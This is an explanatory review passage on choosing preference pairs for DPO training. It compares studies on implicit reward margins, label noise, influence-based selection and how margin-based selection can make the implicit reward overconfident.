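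Noise still doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Both used UltraFeedback, but the pairs with the lowest margins helped slightly in Qi and colleagues' study and did severe damage in Deng and colleagues' study. Deng and colleagues selected a more extreme group, 2,000 pairs or about 3% of the dataset, and used a different model to calculate the margins. If Qi and colleagues' scoring model agreed with nearly all the UltraFeedback labels, their lowest tenth would contain many pairs that really are close in quality, while Deng and colleagues' most negative group would contain few. Counting the negative margins in each selection would test this explanation.

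### Which model supplies the margin

Qi and colleagues computed margins with three pairs of models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families. Reward models trained on the preference pairs selected from Skywork using these margins scored 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% on RewardBench. Qi and colleagues conclude that preference pairs that are difficult for one model are generally difficult for others, but the three selections could have led to similar scores without containing the same pairs.

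*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. The pairs its method selected for different models overlapped more within a model family than between families. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 gave strongly correlated implicit margins. A small model may therefore be a good stand-in for a larger one in the same family, but a less reliable one for a model from another family.

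Zhang and colleagues measured each pair's value as training data directly by calculating its influence, the inner product of its gradient and the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. Training on a pair with high influence should also lower the validation loss. They divided 5,000 training pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third separately. With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin became negative. With the highest third, the loss fell at first but later rose, even though the average margin kept growing. They interpret this as overfitting, in which a few margins become very large while many others shrink. Only the middle third steadily improved both the loss and the average margin.

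Computing influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate it with two scores that together take five minutes to compute. One is the implicit margin, whose correlation with influence was 0.67 in one of their tests. The other is the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on validation data. They keep the pairs in the middle range on both scores, or 52% to 64% of the dataset.

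After DPO training on the selected UltraFeedback pairs, Llama-3.1-8B had an 87.1% win rate on AlpacaEval against the same model before preference training. The win rate was 78.4% after training on the full dataset and 61.2% after training on the pairs that the rule had dropped. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding win rates were 71.5%, 63.9% and 58.3%. The combined rule did better than the implicit margin alone, so these gains are not evidence for the margin by itself.

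Using pairs with mid-range margins is a partial compromise. Pairs with very low margins are risky because their labels may be wrong, as Deng and colleagues also found. The value of pairs with very high margins depends on whether the model being trained has already learned them. Zhang and colleagues computed margins after the model had trained on the same pairs for one epoch, so a large margin could mean that little was left to learn. Deng and colleagues computed margins with a separate model and then trained a fresh policy. The fresh policy's own margins all started at zero, so even the clearest pairs began with a gradient weight of one half.

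### A side effect on calibration

Deng and colleagues support large margins with a theoretical argument about noise. Random label errors make the learned reward smaller than the true one. Selecting large margins makes it larger, because the selected pairs have few reversed labels and their preferences look stronger than they are. They present this as a way to offset the noise, but the two effects are not guaranteed to cancel. They also warn that if the selected pairs can all be ranked correctly, the learned reward can grow without limit, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

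This is a problem for a developer who wants to use the implicit preference probability later. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time on many similar pairs, and the scoring model also favours A. Keeping only pairs with positive margins removes the 30% of labels that favoured B. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the best-fitting margin is infinite instead of 0.85. Selecting pairs by agreement with the scoring model can therefore improve the policy while making the implicit reward more overconfident. The main experiments in these studies measured policy quality and reward-model accuracy, which would not reveal this overconfidence.
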